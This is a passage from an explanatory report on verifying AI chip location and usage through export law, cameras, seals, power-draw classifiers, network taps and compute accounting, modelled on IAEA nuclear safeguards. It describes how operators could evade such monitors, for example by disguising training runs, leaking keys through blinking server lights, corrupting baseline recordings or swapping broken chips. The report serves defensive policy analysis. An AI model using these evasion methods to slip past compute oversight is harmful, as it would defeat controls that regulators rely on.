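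Foster says Nvidia was much less doubtful in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could implement the bill's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster did not ask the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting chip-tracking tools voluntarily.

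Foster is recalling private conversations about his own bill, so his account is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Nvidia has done since. On 30 November, the company announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

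That would be accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. It doesn't show how well the software would work against an owner trying to fake a chip's location, and Nvidia could drop the requirement at any time. A law would prevent Nvidia from dropping it only if the Commerce Department chose pings as the way to verify location.

Some opposition to the Act has little to do with feasibility. Beijing called it and two related bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and some foreign buyers worry about backdoors.

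### Where the bill stands

The congressional record of the bill's progress, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, lists a recorded committee vote of 42–0 on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance reported the same result. Bloomberg reported a voice vote, but the congressional record is the better authority.

The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, the Chip Security Act was in a package of changes to the Senate's version, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, describes significant opposition in the technology industry to all three. The House passed its version of the defense bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's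 *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and the two chambers had to negotiate a common text.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one needed to add all three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators had kept the choice of methods.

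The text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. A report on it by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), describes a cap on chip shipments to China and a ban on licences for the most advanced chips. The report doesn't mention tracking, so it doesn't show whether the bill includes the Chip Security Act, or in what form. As of 9 December 2026, the Act was not law. If the Act became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines unchanged, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms and until about December 2030 to require stronger ones.

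## Cameras, exits and monitoring data in a data center

Cameras require no changes to the chips they monitor, so if the Chip Security Act passed, the Commerce Department could ask for them at foreign data centers before chipmakers had redesigned anything. But the IAEA developed its camera rules for places such as spent-fuel ponds, where very little moves, whereas technicians in a data center move parts every day.

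### How often to take a picture

IAEA cameras generally have to cover the whole of an area, such as a spent-fuel pond, and catch any moving item in at least two pictures. A single picture of a cask beside a door doesn't show whether the cask is arriving or leaving. The IAEA's 2011 manual therefore calls for an interval between pictures much shorter than the fastest possible removal would take.

If an item stays in view for a time *T*, and the camera takes a picture every *Δ*, two pictures are certain to include the item only when

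*Δ* ≤ *T* ÷ 2

*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) gives intervals between pictures of one second to ten minutes or more. Intervals can be longer in storage areas because nobody can move the material without first setting up a crane. Still pictures use less battery power than film and are easier to analyse.

Cameras work best where little happens, because almost every picture is the same. Software picks out the few that differ, and an inspector checks them against the operator's reports. In a busy room, routine activity changes many pictures too, so a theft can go unnoticed.

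A camera also needs light, so the IAEA has battery-powered lamps as a backup. Someone could fool a camera by holding a photograph of the scene in front of the lens, and in 2011 the agency was developing a laser range finder to detect such tricks. Weaknesses like these are one reason the IAEA often pairs a camera with a seal where material is hard to reach. A power cut could stop two identical cameras at once, but it wouldn't open a wire seal. A newer device, the laser curtain, detects anyone entering a defined area. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities as an alternative to sealing each cask.

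### The same rule in a data hall

An AI chip is small enough for a technician to carry out in a backpack. The technician could cross a camera's view in ten seconds, so the camera would have to take a picture at least every five seconds. The IAEA's cameras can already take one every second.

A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would have about 1,390 racks. If each camera covered ten racks, the site would need about 140 cameras. If each camera took a picture about every five seconds, together they would take 2.4 million pictures a day. Two cameras at a spent-fuel pond, each taking a picture every ten minutes, would take 288 a day.

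Software could discard the pictures of empty aisles. How many would remain depends largely on how often technicians repair something, and the published figures are far apart. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. Meta's record of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips suggests a much higher rate. Meta attributed 148 interruptions in 54 days to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' memory. If each of those had led to a replacement, the yearly rate would have been

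(220 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

This is probably too high, since technicians can sometimes fix a chip by restarting it. The table applies both rates to the 100,000-chip site and assumes that technicians open a rack once for each chip they replace.

| | At 0.45% a year | At 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips removed in a year | 450 | 9,000 |
| Chips removed in a day | About 1 | About 25 |
| Average time between openings of one rack | About 3 years | About 8 weeks |

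Technicians also open racks to replace cables, fans and power supplies. If the owner replaced every chip after five years, another 20,000 chips a year would leave the data center on average, although an inspector could arrange to attend planned replacements.

At the higher rate, reviewers would have to match 25 removals a day with repair records. The IAEA has authorized deep-learning software to help review surveillance pictures at seven facilities in Canada, and says it greatly reduces inspectors' review time. Software for a data hall would also have to tell a technician carrying a chip from one carrying a fan, or at least flag both.

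Ordinary seals on the racks would be manageable at 450 openings a year. At 9,000 openings, one data center would use about a third as many seals as the 26,000 the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Someone would also have to attach a new seal after every repair, and the seal would be much weaker evidence if the owner's staff attached it.

A reusable electronic seal such as EOSS would suit a data center better, because opening it only adds an entry to its log. Fournier writes that the IAEA lets operators attach and detach such seals themselves. The seal can also trigger a camera, so reviewers could focus on the pictures taken around each opening while software searched the rest for anyone who reached a chip without opening the door.

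Repairs also give a dishonest owner an excuse to remove working chips. If a site expects 450 failures a year, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 21 (the square root of 450), so 40 extra removals would not stand out. At a site that expects 9,000 failures, 190 extra removals would not stand out either. An unusual failure rate might expose a large theft, but to catch a small one, the verifier would have to account for each chip that technicians removed.

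### Watching the exits

A data center has far fewer exits than racks. The IAEA tries to cover every credible route out of a nuclear site, so that material can leave only at points where inspectors expect to measure it.

Arms-control inspectors have relied on monitoring exits even more heavily. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes 30 American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under a 1987 treaty. For 13 years, the teams watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way.

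Inspectors at a data center would have to search people's bags, which the inspectors at Votkinsk didn't have to do because an SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long. Data center inspectors would also have to watch emergency exits and any opening large enough to pass a chip through. At the loading dock, they could compare outgoing equipment with the inventory and have working chips sign a random number with their device keys.

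Many of the chips that leave will be broken, and a broken chip may be unable to sign. An owner could send out a working chip, claim that it had failed, and keep a dead one to make up the count. The verifier could require the owner to store failed chips in a sealed cage until an inspector had examined them. The owner could also destroy them in front of a camera, but would then have nothing to return to the manufacturer under warranty. If the owner did return the chips, the manufacturer could confirm which ones had arrived and whether they were broken.

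Exit monitoring could also detect a sale to a forbidden user across town, because the servers have to leave the building. Location checks miss such a sale.

### Chips already in use

Many AI chips already in use were not designed to report on themselves to a regulator. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. They think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. More generally, they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

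A later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a treaty that would limit the computing power anyone could keep outside a monitored facility to that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, but fewer inspections might be necessary as developers added monitoring functions to the chips themselves.

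Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, of everyone who enters or leaves, and of which devices they touch inside. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the US non-profit where Scher also works. Cameras, other sensors or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds could do the monitoring. The monitored equipment would include network taps, which record evidence of what the chips compute. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the equipment. Cankaya doubts that seals and similar protections can fully withstand a highly capable state in the near future, so uses them only as additional layers.

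Cankaya wants such a system to take weeks or months to deploy, use parts that manufacturers already sell, and cost less than 10% of the value of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, so the 10% limit would be $310 million. The IAEA has spent a similar amount, over €259 million, on all the equipment in its safeguards register, about 55,600 items at its headquarters and in 59 states. Even 1%, or $31 million, would buy many cameras, although guards and inspectors would add annual costs.

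Physical monitoring could verify the location of chips in declared buildings about as well for a five-year-old chip model as for a new one. It can't find chips that smugglers removed before the first count, or chips in a building that the verifier doesn't know about. Cameras also show very little about what a chip is computing, and they depend on the host's continued consent, as Iran showed when it removed IAEA cameras.

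### From the camera to the verifier

A picture of an untouched rack is worthless if the owner could have substituted one from last month. The IAEA's current type of camera therefore protects each picture from the moment of capture:

1. A sealed core inside the camera holds the image sensor and the secret keys. It has its own tamper detection, separate from the outer housing.
2. The camera adds a time or counter value to the picture and signs both. Any later change makes the signature invalid, and a replayed picture has the wrong time.
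3. The camera encrypts the picture and keeps a copy, in case the connection fails.
4. If the state has agreed, the system sends the data through an encrypted connection to IAEA headquarters in Vienna or a regional office. Otherwise, inspectors collect it on their next visit.
5. The IAEA's review software checks the signature and decrypts the picture for an inspector.

The signature provides authentication, which the 2011 manual calls the most important security requirement for this data. It shows which camera took the picture and when, but not whether the scene was genuine. In the Super Micro case, a properly signed picture of the warehouse could have shown thousands of dummy servers.

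Encryption keeps monitoring data private, sometimes even from the plant's operator. An operator who knew a sensor's exact readings and accuracy could take small amounts of material and keep every false declaration within the margin of error. Cameras in a data center would raise a similar problem, because an owner who could see every picture would know where the blind spots were.

Each night, the IAEA also collects health reports from its remotely connected equipment. These include battery charge, temperature, faults and signs of tampering. Technicians normally review the reports daily, and within three working days at most, so they can deal with a failing camera long before the next inspection. The reports need encryption too, because an attacker who learned that a backup battery was dead would know when to cut the main power.

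The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems had more than 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. It calculates this from the number of failures per use of a system, so the figure doesn't mean that each camera was recording 99.9% of the time.

In 2023, the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission. Fournier reported over 1,400 cameras in 2016, so the number has hardly changed. The 140 cameras in the data-hall example would be about a tenth of the agency's worldwide total.

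### Sharing cameras with the owner

Most large data centers already have security cameras, and owners may not want a second set. But if the owner controls the recordings, the verifier has to trust the owner not to edit them.

The IAEA already shares some equipment with operators, states and other inspectorates. In the year to June 2025, state and regional authorities supplied surveillance cameras for joint use. This can work because the keys stay inside the camera's sealed core, so someone else can buy the camera or replace its outer parts without being able to forge its pictures.

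The order in which people see the data also matters. In 2009, the IAEA introduced an automated system in which the operator or state first submits an encrypted declaration. The system releases the IAEA's stored data for that facility to the authorities only after the declaration passes several checks. The operator therefore has to decide what to declare before seeing what the camera recorded. A data center owner could similarly submit the week's repair records before receiving a copy of the pictures.

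### What the owner needs to hide

The IAEA has to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, and it generally doesn't give individual states detailed data from its equipment. A data center's most valuable secrets are usually digital, such as model weights (the numbers that training produces), code and customers' data. A camera in an aisle can't normally record these, but it can record how many chips the owner has, how they are connected and cooled, and when new ones arrive, all of which competitors and foreign governments would like to know.

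A spy who had planted software on the servers could also make the servers' indicator lights blink in code. If a camera could see 1,000 lights and took a picture every five seconds, it would capture about 200 bits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 1,200 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in a single picture. The owner could cover the lights, or insist on camera angles that show the rack doors and little else.

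Cankaya's design would not let confidential data leave the building, even in encrypted form. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio or sound signals and send the verifier only an alarm. This protects the owner well but leaves the verifier little to examine afterward. Fournier writes that monitoring data at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant goes in real time to an IAEA inspection center on site. As a compromise, inspectors at a data center could likewise review pictures in a locked room there and send out only their conclusions.

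Owners may also care who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This may be partly because bodies such as the IAEA can't keep people at all of the hundreds of sites they cover. But a Malaysian cloud company might also be more willing to send pictures of its data halls to an international agency than to the US Commerce Department.

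## Unattended process monitoring and proof of what chips compute

A camera can show that nobody has removed a rack of AI chips, but it shows almost nothing about what the chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, because an operator can misuse a reactor or a centrifuge plant while inspectors are away, without moving anything. The IAEA therefore also installs sensors that measure the process continuously.

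The IAEA's 2011 manual describes several families of unattended monitors. Each has a tamper-indicating cabinet with a computer and backup power. Before installing one, the agency runs it on simulated signals at headquarters for at least 90 days, then a typical gap between inspectors' visits.

### Heat from a reactor

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons, so inspectors want to know how hard it has been running. At research reactors, the IAEA can work this out from the cooling water with its advanced thermohydraulic power monitor:

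1. Ultrasonic sensors measure how fast water flows through the primary cooling loop, the pipes that carry heat away from the reactor core.
2. Temperature sensors show how much the water warms up as it passes the core.
3. The system calculates the reactor's power from the flow and the temperature rise, and adds it up over time to get the total energy.
4. Inspectors compare the result with the power the operator declared, and judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of plutonium.

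The calculation in the third step is a heat balance:

*P* = *ṁ* × *c* × Δ*T*

Here *P* is the power, *ṁ* is the mass of water flowing past each second, *c* is the heat capacity of water (about 4,186 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius) and Δ*T* is the temperature rise. If 20 kg of water flows past each second and warms by 12 degrees, it carries away

20 × 4,186 × 12 ≈ 1,000,000 watts, or 1 MW.

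Operators of research reactors can rearrange the core, which changes the radiation around it. The heat balance still works because it doesn't use radiation readings.

A reactor's heat output limits how much plutonium it can make, because every fission releases nearly the same energy and only two or three neutrons. One neutron has to cause the next fission, and others escape or are absorbed by the reactor's structure. An ordinary reactor therefore makes at most about one plutonium atom per fission, or roughly 1 gram for each megawatt-day of heat. At that rate, a 1 MW reactor would need about 22 years to make a significant quantity (8 kg), and a 25 MW reactor would need about 320 days.

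### Centrifuges and tanks

A centrifuge plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium hexafluoride gas. The IAEA's continuous enrichment monitor (CEMO) checks that the plant isn't producing highly enriched uranium. A detector on a pipe carrying the product counts gamma rays with an energy typical of uranium-235. The count also rises when there is more gas in the pipe, so the monitor gauges the amount of gas by measuring how much radiation from a small cadmium source passes through it. If the gamma count doubles while the amount of gas stays the same, the enrichment has doubled.

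CEMO calculates the enrichment but gives inspectors only what the manual calls "go/no go information". It transmits a report on its condition twice a day, and sends an alarm if it can't confirm that the uranium is low-enriched or if it develops a fault.

At reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to recover plutonium, the IAEA uses a solution measurement and monitoring system on selected tanks. The plant blows gas through tubes that end at different depths in the liquid, and the deeper the end of a tube, the more pressure this takes. For two tubes whose ends are a height *h* apart, the pressure difference Δ*p* gives the liquid's density:

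*ρ* = Δ*p* ÷ (*g* × *h*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the ends are 0.25 m apart and the pressures differ by 3,430 pascals, the density is about 1,400 kg per cubic metre. The system can then work out the depth of the liquid, and from the tank's shape, its volume.

The software identifies the patterns that normal filling, holding, sampling and transfers produce, and checks whether the process is following its declared operation. It doesn't have to be programmed with examples of theft. If the operator has declared that a tank will stay closed all week and the level drops on Wednesday night, the software alerts an inspector.

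### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

Water flowing through a data center at 20 kg per second and warming by 12 degrees carries away 1 MW of heat. About 830 Nvidia B200 chips give off that much at their maximum of 1,200 watts each, or fewer if the rest of the server is included. An inspector could use the measurement to check that a supposedly idle hall was idle, or that a building didn't hold far more working chips than its owner had declared.

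The heat doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, serving users or forecasting the weather. Ansari makes a similar point about climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study of how often power-based detection of training would raise false alarms.

Power is also a poor measure of how much a chip has computed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured an Nvidia A100 chip using about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per arithmetic operation. This 25-fold range arises mainly because some number formats need much more energy than others. By contrast, the energy per fission barely varies, which is why the heat balance works so well for reactors.

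Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared computing a perfect power meter could miss, assuming that the verifier could confirm the declared work had run. Their worst-case limit was 1.16 times the most the chip could compute in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because an A100 runs some formats faster than others. It assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. However, a schedule they constructed could still hide at least 0.41 times that same maximum.

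Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still be the capacity of 5,900 chips.

### Five ways to learn more

Researchers have proposed several ways to learn what a chip is doing. Most lead to some form of usage attestation, a signed statement of what or how much a chip has computed.

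| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Power, temperature, memory use or network traffic | A label such as "training" or "undeclared" | The sensors, and the recordings used to set up the software |
| On-chip counters | Operations as the chip performs them | A total | The counter, the firmware and the device key |
| Confidential computing | The software loaded into protected memory | A signed fingerprint of that software | The chipmaker's hardware and firmware |
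| Network taps with re-execution | Data traffic and the operator's stored records | A match or mismatch for each sample | The taps, the guards around the building and the computers that rerun the work |
| Guarantee processor | The AI chip's instructions and data | Signed receipts, or a yes-or-no answer | The processor, its software and its enclosure |

### The 95% figure

Workload classification uses software to infer the type of computation from measurements such as power draw. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, cites 95% accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads". Ansari repeats the figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training.

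The original result is narrower. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used software to identify which neural network a job was using from records of power, temperature, memory and processor use on a computing cluster at MIT. The software was slightly more than 95% accurate, but all 3,430 jobs in the data were deep learning, the kind of AI that uses large neural networks. The study did not test whether the software could distinguish AI from other computing, such as weather forecasting, or distinguish training a model from serving users.

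The setting was also cooperative, since the jobs were created for the dataset by running well-known networks and labelling them by hand (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*). Tang, Chen and colleagues' own best accuracy was 93%. Many jobs used several chips, which gave Weiss and colleagues 19,481 chip recordings. They apparently divided these at random between setting up the software and testing it, so recordings of the same job could appear in both groups, which may have made the test easier.

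### Tests against disguised training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software could detect training that operators try to hide. The software used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, recorded during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across all runs, but with only 43–87% accuracy against the hardest disguises, which it had not encountered before. When training was spread over several chips, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised cases, partly because the chips exchange data in recognizable patterns.

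The software wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. If a data center ran 10,000 jobs and 100 were forbidden training, then at the measured rates the software would catch about 99 of those and also flag about 300 permitted jobs, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

The readings come from a chip that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari say the results hold only if the chip protects its readings from tampering, signs them, and runs monitoring software that nobody has replaced. A probe outside the chip avoids much of this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

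*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports a test using a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, the software distinguished training, inference (using a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of the disguise under test. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% in the cases reported, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

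Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took an approach much closer to the IAEA's tank monitor. He recorded the current that an H200 drew during permitted work and had software flag anything different, rather than teaching the software to recognize training. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. When he ran it continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes that he scored, typically within three seconds.

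An alarm from this system means only that the work was undeclared. The system was also in alarm almost all the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

The system depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. If a permitted task is missing, the software may raise constant alarms, so the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. But some faulty or corrupted recordings made the software miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the system with work it should flag.

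Kimpson's test used one chip and one small model, and produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a single chip would produce about 245 false alarms in 90 days, the length of the IAEA's bench test. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and a longer trial might show that it is much lower. A data center with thousands of chips would need a rate several orders of magnitude lower.

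### One meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data, typically about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows the cycle even when its speed drifts.

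In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. A day contains 288 recordings, so a verifier who investigated every alarm would face about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues report that the software could miss up to 73% of five-minute recordings when training used the most effective disguise, but combining a day's evidence caught at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

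They had no measurements from a real data center, and other workloads with a similar cycle also trigger the detector. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also looking at the number of chips, how steadily they run and how they communicate, using measurements from chips or network switches. Ansari rates classification as deployable now in cooperative settings and near-term against operators who try to evade it. The 2026 results broadly support that rating, though the best ones come from single chips or simulations.

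### Counting operations

Some rules depend on how much computing went into a model. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip could help verify such a limit by counting its own operations.

If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, together they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Each chip's counter would then read only about 10²¹, so the verifier has to add up the counters. The verifier also has to establish which chips worked on the same model, because a chip that spent the month on weather forecasts might have a similar count.

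According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and data traffic. They were designed for debugging, and the chip's owner can reach them through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. A stronger proposal is to put thousands of small security circuits on the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

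Ansari found no measurements of how accurate governance counters are, and cites an assessment that no working prototype existed. Leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop the counters, and it could take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### Proving which software ran

Confidential computing keeps a program and its data in protected memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before the work starts, the processor computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does, and signs the hash with its device key. A verifier who has already reviewed that software can compare the signed hash with the hash of the reviewed version and confirm that the same version was loaded.

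Cloud customers use this to protect their data from the company that owns the chips, whereas a regulator would use it to learn about the owner's work. O'Gara and colleagues think it could prove specific facts about that work without disclosing code or data. The hash comparison is practically exact, but somebody still has to establish what the software does. A valid attestation for one job also gives no information about other jobs on other chips.

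*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, says that security features in the chip could give a verifier the clearest view of how it is used. The paper also describes severe security problems, including suppliers that one side may not trust. A verifier would have to confirm which code, model and data were used even if the operator had tried to obscure them, which the paper lists as an open research problem. It adds that chips without adequate security might have to be replaced.

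Basic versions are already on sale, but they are not ready to serve as proof between rival states. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, also warns that confidential computing can slow computation substantially, particularly when training models on large amounts of data.

### Recording traffic and rerunning samples

Another approach leaves the chips alone and records the data passing through the cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose placing a network tap on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. The verification would work as follows:

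1. The tap computes a hash of everything that passes and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where the verifier can't read it.
4. The facility reruns the declared work on the stored inputs and checks whether it produces the stored outputs.

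The operator can't alter the records afterward without detection, because the changed data would not match the hashes. The encrypted declarations that operators submit before seeing IAEA camera data serve the same purpose.

The arithmetic of random checks is the same as for dummy servers in a warehouse. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1% of records were false, regardless of total traffic. If only one record in a million were false, the chance would fall to 0.3%.

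Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The operator can use an optical splitter to copy the signal going to the verifier and confirm that it contains only hashes. Guards still have to make sure there is no other link out of the building. The taps are meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the building unnoticed, but they don't stop anyone from running that work inside.

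Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design doesn't cover the rerunning in the fourth step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers tapping the connections between servers or individual chips, which would give a more detailed view of the work but require far more taps.

Checking a computation by rerunning it is difficult because computers round numbers after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many users it is serving, so a rerun can produce a slightly different answer even if nobody cheated. In a language model, that small difference can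 change one word, which can then change the rest of the text.

*LLM-42* (2026) makes the original run repeatable. The system generates text in the usual way, recomputes it in a fixed order and releases only the words that match. *DiFR* (2025) instead compares the model's output with that of a trusted copy and allows for small differences. Both use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), *DiFR* could detect almost perfectly whether someone had swapped in a compressed version of the model.

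Both methods are for inference. For training, the verifier would probably rerun only short samples, since repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original. Even rerunning 1% of a training run that used 10,000 chips for 29 days would occupy 100 chips for 29 days. Those chips would have to be in a cluster that both sides trusted, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work that remains to be done.

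### Accounting for every chip-hour

Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor in their FlexHEG enclosure should issue signed receipts for the AI chip's work. A developer could use these receipts to show, for example, that a deployed model had certain safeguards.

Proving that something didn't happen is harder. A receipt for a small training run doesn't rule out a larger one. Petrie and colleagues address this with compute accounting, in which the developer produces receipts for everything its chips did and shows that the total equals the chips' capacity.

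Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its receipts cover 500,000 chip-hours of weather simulation, 180,000 of inference and 30,000 of idle time. That leaves 10,000 chip-hours, or 1.4%, for the company to explain. If the receipts instead covered all 720,000 chip-hours and showed only weather simulation or idle time, they could be combined into one statement that the chips did no AI work that month, without revealing the simulations.

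Material accountancy balances nuclear material in much the same way. Compute accounting has the advantage that the guarantee processor can record idle time exactly, but it has the same gap, because the books can balance while the company uses undeclared chips.

Nobody has published accuracy figures for guarantee processors in use. Ansari lists them among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and notes that the cost of passing all of a chip's data through a second processor is an open question. Petrie and Aarne estimate a cost of about 3% for encrypting the fast links between chips, but that is only part of the total.

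### Yes-or-no answers

A guarantee processor could issue a signed yes or no on whether, for example, a training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations. CEMO's go/no-go report is similar. In both cases the verifier receives very little of the operator's confidential information and can't easily collect more than the two sides agreed to.

CEMO also sends an alarm when it can't confirm that the uranium is low-enriched, including when the measurement fails. A usage attestation could follow the same rule, with a missing or unreadable receipt counting as unconfirmed. The regular health reports matter too, because without them a broken monitor would look the same as a compliant plant.

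Uranium enrichment is a physical property of the gas in the pipe, and the line between low-enriched and highly enriched has long been fixed. A chip has no equivalent property that separates permitted work from forbidden work. Somebody has to define the difference in software, including what counts as a single training run, and may have to revise the definition as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

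A positive result for one training run also does not show whether the developer continued the run on other chips, so the verifier would need to account for the compute used across all the developer's chips. CEMO has a similar limitation because it monitors only the pipes where the IAEA has installed it.

An inspector who doubts a CEMO reading can take a sample of the gas and have a laboratory measure it. To check a chip's record of what it computed, a verifier would have to ask the operator for the original code and data and rerun part of the work, which is possible only if the operator has kept them.

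## Physical access when the monitored party owns the device

An operator can stop a verifier from rerunning a past computation by deleting old data. An owner with enough time and equipment could also attack the device that signs the records. IAEA equipment faces the same risk because it spends months in buildings the agency doesn't control, but inspectors return to examine it. A chip's owner usually keeps the chip and its built-in monitor until they are scrapped.

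### Who holds the device between visits

The IAEA chooses the seal, records its markings, keeps the reference image and knows where its equipment is. In 2009, it carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities, an average of nearly four per facility. Inspectors can replace a suspect seal on the spot and take the old one to Vienna, out of the operator's reach. The agency usually services one type of portable neutron monitor by swapping the whole unit for a fully charged one, which lets its technicians examine the old one.

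The operator may be alone with the equipment for long periods between inspectors' visits. Most seals stay in place for months or years, and the ultrasonic bolts on underwater fuel containers can last for decades. The portable neutron monitor collects data for more than eight weeks without service. Operators' staff can attach some electronic seals, as long as IAEA inspectors check each seal before anyone detaches it. In one plutonium powder process area, the operator owns the 142 neutron detectors that inspectors use, so the agency has to authenticate the measurements.

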